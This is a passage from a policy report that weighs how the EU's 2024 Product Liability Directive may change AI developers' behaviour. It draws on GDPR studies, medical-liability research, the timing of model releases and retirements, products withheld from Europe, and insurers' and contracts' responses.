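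Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 websites and found that they used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors one week after the GDPR began to apply. By the end of 2018 the number was back at its old level. The abrupt drop makes the GDPR the likely cause, and the recovery suggests that firms relaxed when heavy fines did not come quickly.

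Mobile app developers reacted more strongly. Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, estimated that GDPR caused about a third of apps to leave Google's store and that the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users.

The 2024 Directive will probably cause a smaller reaction. It starts on different dates in different countries, exempts existing products and has no regulator that can fine a company. Outsiders can also check a privacy notice easily, but they mostly cannot see how carefully a developer tests a model. But if developers become less careful when no penalty follows, they will have a long time to do so before the first judgment.

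### Liability and invention

The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have studied how liability changes what firms invent in medical technology in the United States, and have found effects in both directions.

*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) examines the makers of polymers for medical implants. After a series of failed implants, patients sued the suppliers of the raw material as well as the implant makers. Suppliers earned little from this market and faced enormous claims, and large chemical companies stopped selling to implant makers. Patents on implants fell sharply compared with other medical technologies, while the suppliers' own polymer research showed no significant change. Congress protected suppliers of raw materials in 1998.

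Makers of AI models are in a similar position to the polymer suppliers whose materials went into medical implants. A company that sells access to a general model for a small fee can be liable, as the maker of a component, for an overdose caused by someone else's insulin app, and it could respond by refusing medical customers. The analogy has limits, because the large AI companies want health care customers, while the polymer suppliers did not need the implant market.

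*Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) found that patents on medical devices fell in American states that limited doctors' liability, most of all in fields where patients sue often. Doctors who fear lawsuits will pay for equipment that reduces the risk, so weaker liability reduced demand for it. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021) found that patents on ways to limit radiation doses increased after patients received overdoses from medical scanners, which led to both lawsuits and publicity.

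These studies compare affected fields with similar unaffected ones, which makes them better evidence of cause than surveys. For AI, they suggest that delay postpones both developers' care and demand for safety tools, such as systems that monitor agents or log their actions. Nobody has yet measured this effect for AI.

### AI releases around two start dates

AI developers faced a comparable start date on 2 August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. Models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply, which gave developers a reason to release models before the duties began.

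OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days too late for the exemption. Two days earlier, it had published the weights of its gpt-oss models, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1. Both companies could have released their models a few days sooner if the exemption had mattered much to them. But the duties consist largely of documentation, so the exemption would have saved them little work. This minor advantage did not change the timing of three important releases, though a larger one might have.

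Amazon's Ergo came out on 1 December 2026, a week before the 2024 Directive's cut-off. The timing fits an attempt to avoid the new rules, but Amazon has not given that reason, and coincidence is a good explanation. If six large developers each release a model every two months, there is about a 50% chance of at least one release in any given week. A rush to beat the cut-off would produce an unusual number of European launches in early December followed by a quiet period, and it is too soon to check for that pattern.

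Januschewsky, the Austrian developer, is a small counterexample. He plans to start his beta test after the cut-off date, although he knows the date and thinks the new rules matter more to small software firms than the AI Act does. His app carries little risk of serious injury, so he has less to gain from an early start than the maker of an insulin app.

### How long hosted models stay on offer

A developer that wanted to prolong its exemption would keep a 2026 model available for longer than usual. Anthropic's published retirement dates give a baseline. Claude 3 Sonnet was available for about 16 months (March 2024 to July 2025), Claude 3 Opus for about 22 months (March 2024 to January 2026), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 16 months (June 2024 to October 2025).

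Three models from one company are a small sample, and their retirement had nothing to do with the 2024 Directive. Running an old model uses computing power that a newer one could use. If the pattern held, models released in December 2026 would be retired between April and October 2028, and only models that stayed available longer would show a change in behaviour.

These lifetimes are shorter than the 30 months the central forecast allows for hosted AI. If courts counted each new model as a new product, the retirement dates would support the faster end of the forecast.

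### AI products withheld from Europe

Several companies have launched AI products later in the EU than elsewhere, or not at all. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features because of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. The features reached European iPhones the following spring. A month after Apple's announcement, Meta said it would not release its models that process images in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its licence for Llama 3.2 then gave no rights to those models to companies and individuals based in the EU, though Europeans could use other firms' products that contained them.

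Companies named regulation as the cause, which is better evidence than timing alone. But such statements are also part of their lobbying, and Apple and Meta were in dispute with the Commission at the time. Neither company blamed product liability. No developer seems to have announced that it is withholding an AI product from Germany or the whole EU because of the 2024 Directive.

The Meta case shows that a developer can use a licence to withhold even downloadable weights, although the licence does not stop the files from circulating.

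### Insurers and contracts

Insurers could pass the effect of the new rules on to developers early, because they have to price future claims before any court has ruled. According to a notice to insurance brokers published on the German site FinanzNachrichten on 1 December 2026, the new act could leave businesses with gaps in their cover, and brokers should review existing policies at once. The notice appeared eight days before the act was due to apply and is a direct response to that date, although brokers also earn money when clients buy more insurance. It concerns product liability in general.

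Insurers' best-known moves on AI come from the United States. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wordings, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability insurance. By contrast, the reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover losses from faulty chatbots in 2025. American lawsuits and uncertainty about the technology explain these products at least as well as European law does. Public data do not show how many AI developers in the EU have lost cover or pay more for it.

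Exclusions would worsen the judgment-proof problem among small developers, which have few assets of their own to pay a victim with.

Companies can also try to shift losses by contract, as in JPMorgan's warning to customers who give AI agents their login details. ActuIA reports that the bank also blocks such agents. The warning came on 13 October 2026, eight weeks before the transposition deadline, but it has no visible connection to the deadline, since the new rules would not cover those losses.

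The directive stops developers from limiting their liability to victims, so any response through contracts should appear in those between businesses, for example in clauses that make an app developer reimburse the supplier of its model. No study seems to compare such contracts from before and after the directive's adoption. AI suppliers already limited their liability to business customers before 2024, so a clause that does this in a contract today is not evidence that the directive prompted it.

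### Preparation for the 2024 Directive

No published survey appears to measure how many AI developers have prepared for the new rules. Januschewsky writes that hardly anyone in Austria is thinking about them, but this is one person's impression. Law firms have been urging clients to prepare since the directive was adopted, but their advice doesn't show what clients did.

In October 2026, *Wer haftet, wenn KI einen Fehler macht?* (2026), from the business association Bitkom, announced a guide to liability for companies that use AI. Its examples are a wrong forecast, a faulty payment and an automated decision with expensive consequences. The 2024 Directive mostly does not cover such losses, so the guide is weak evidence of preparation for the Directive, even though it was announced two months before the deadline.

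Device makers had four years between the adoption of their regulation and its start, and the Commission still found them insufficiently prepared. Websites had two years for the GDPR and left much of the work until the end. AI developers also had two years, and most of their existing products are exempt, which gives them less reason to hurry. I therefore expect most of them to review their testing records, logs and contracts only when a German claim, an insurer or a large customer makes them.
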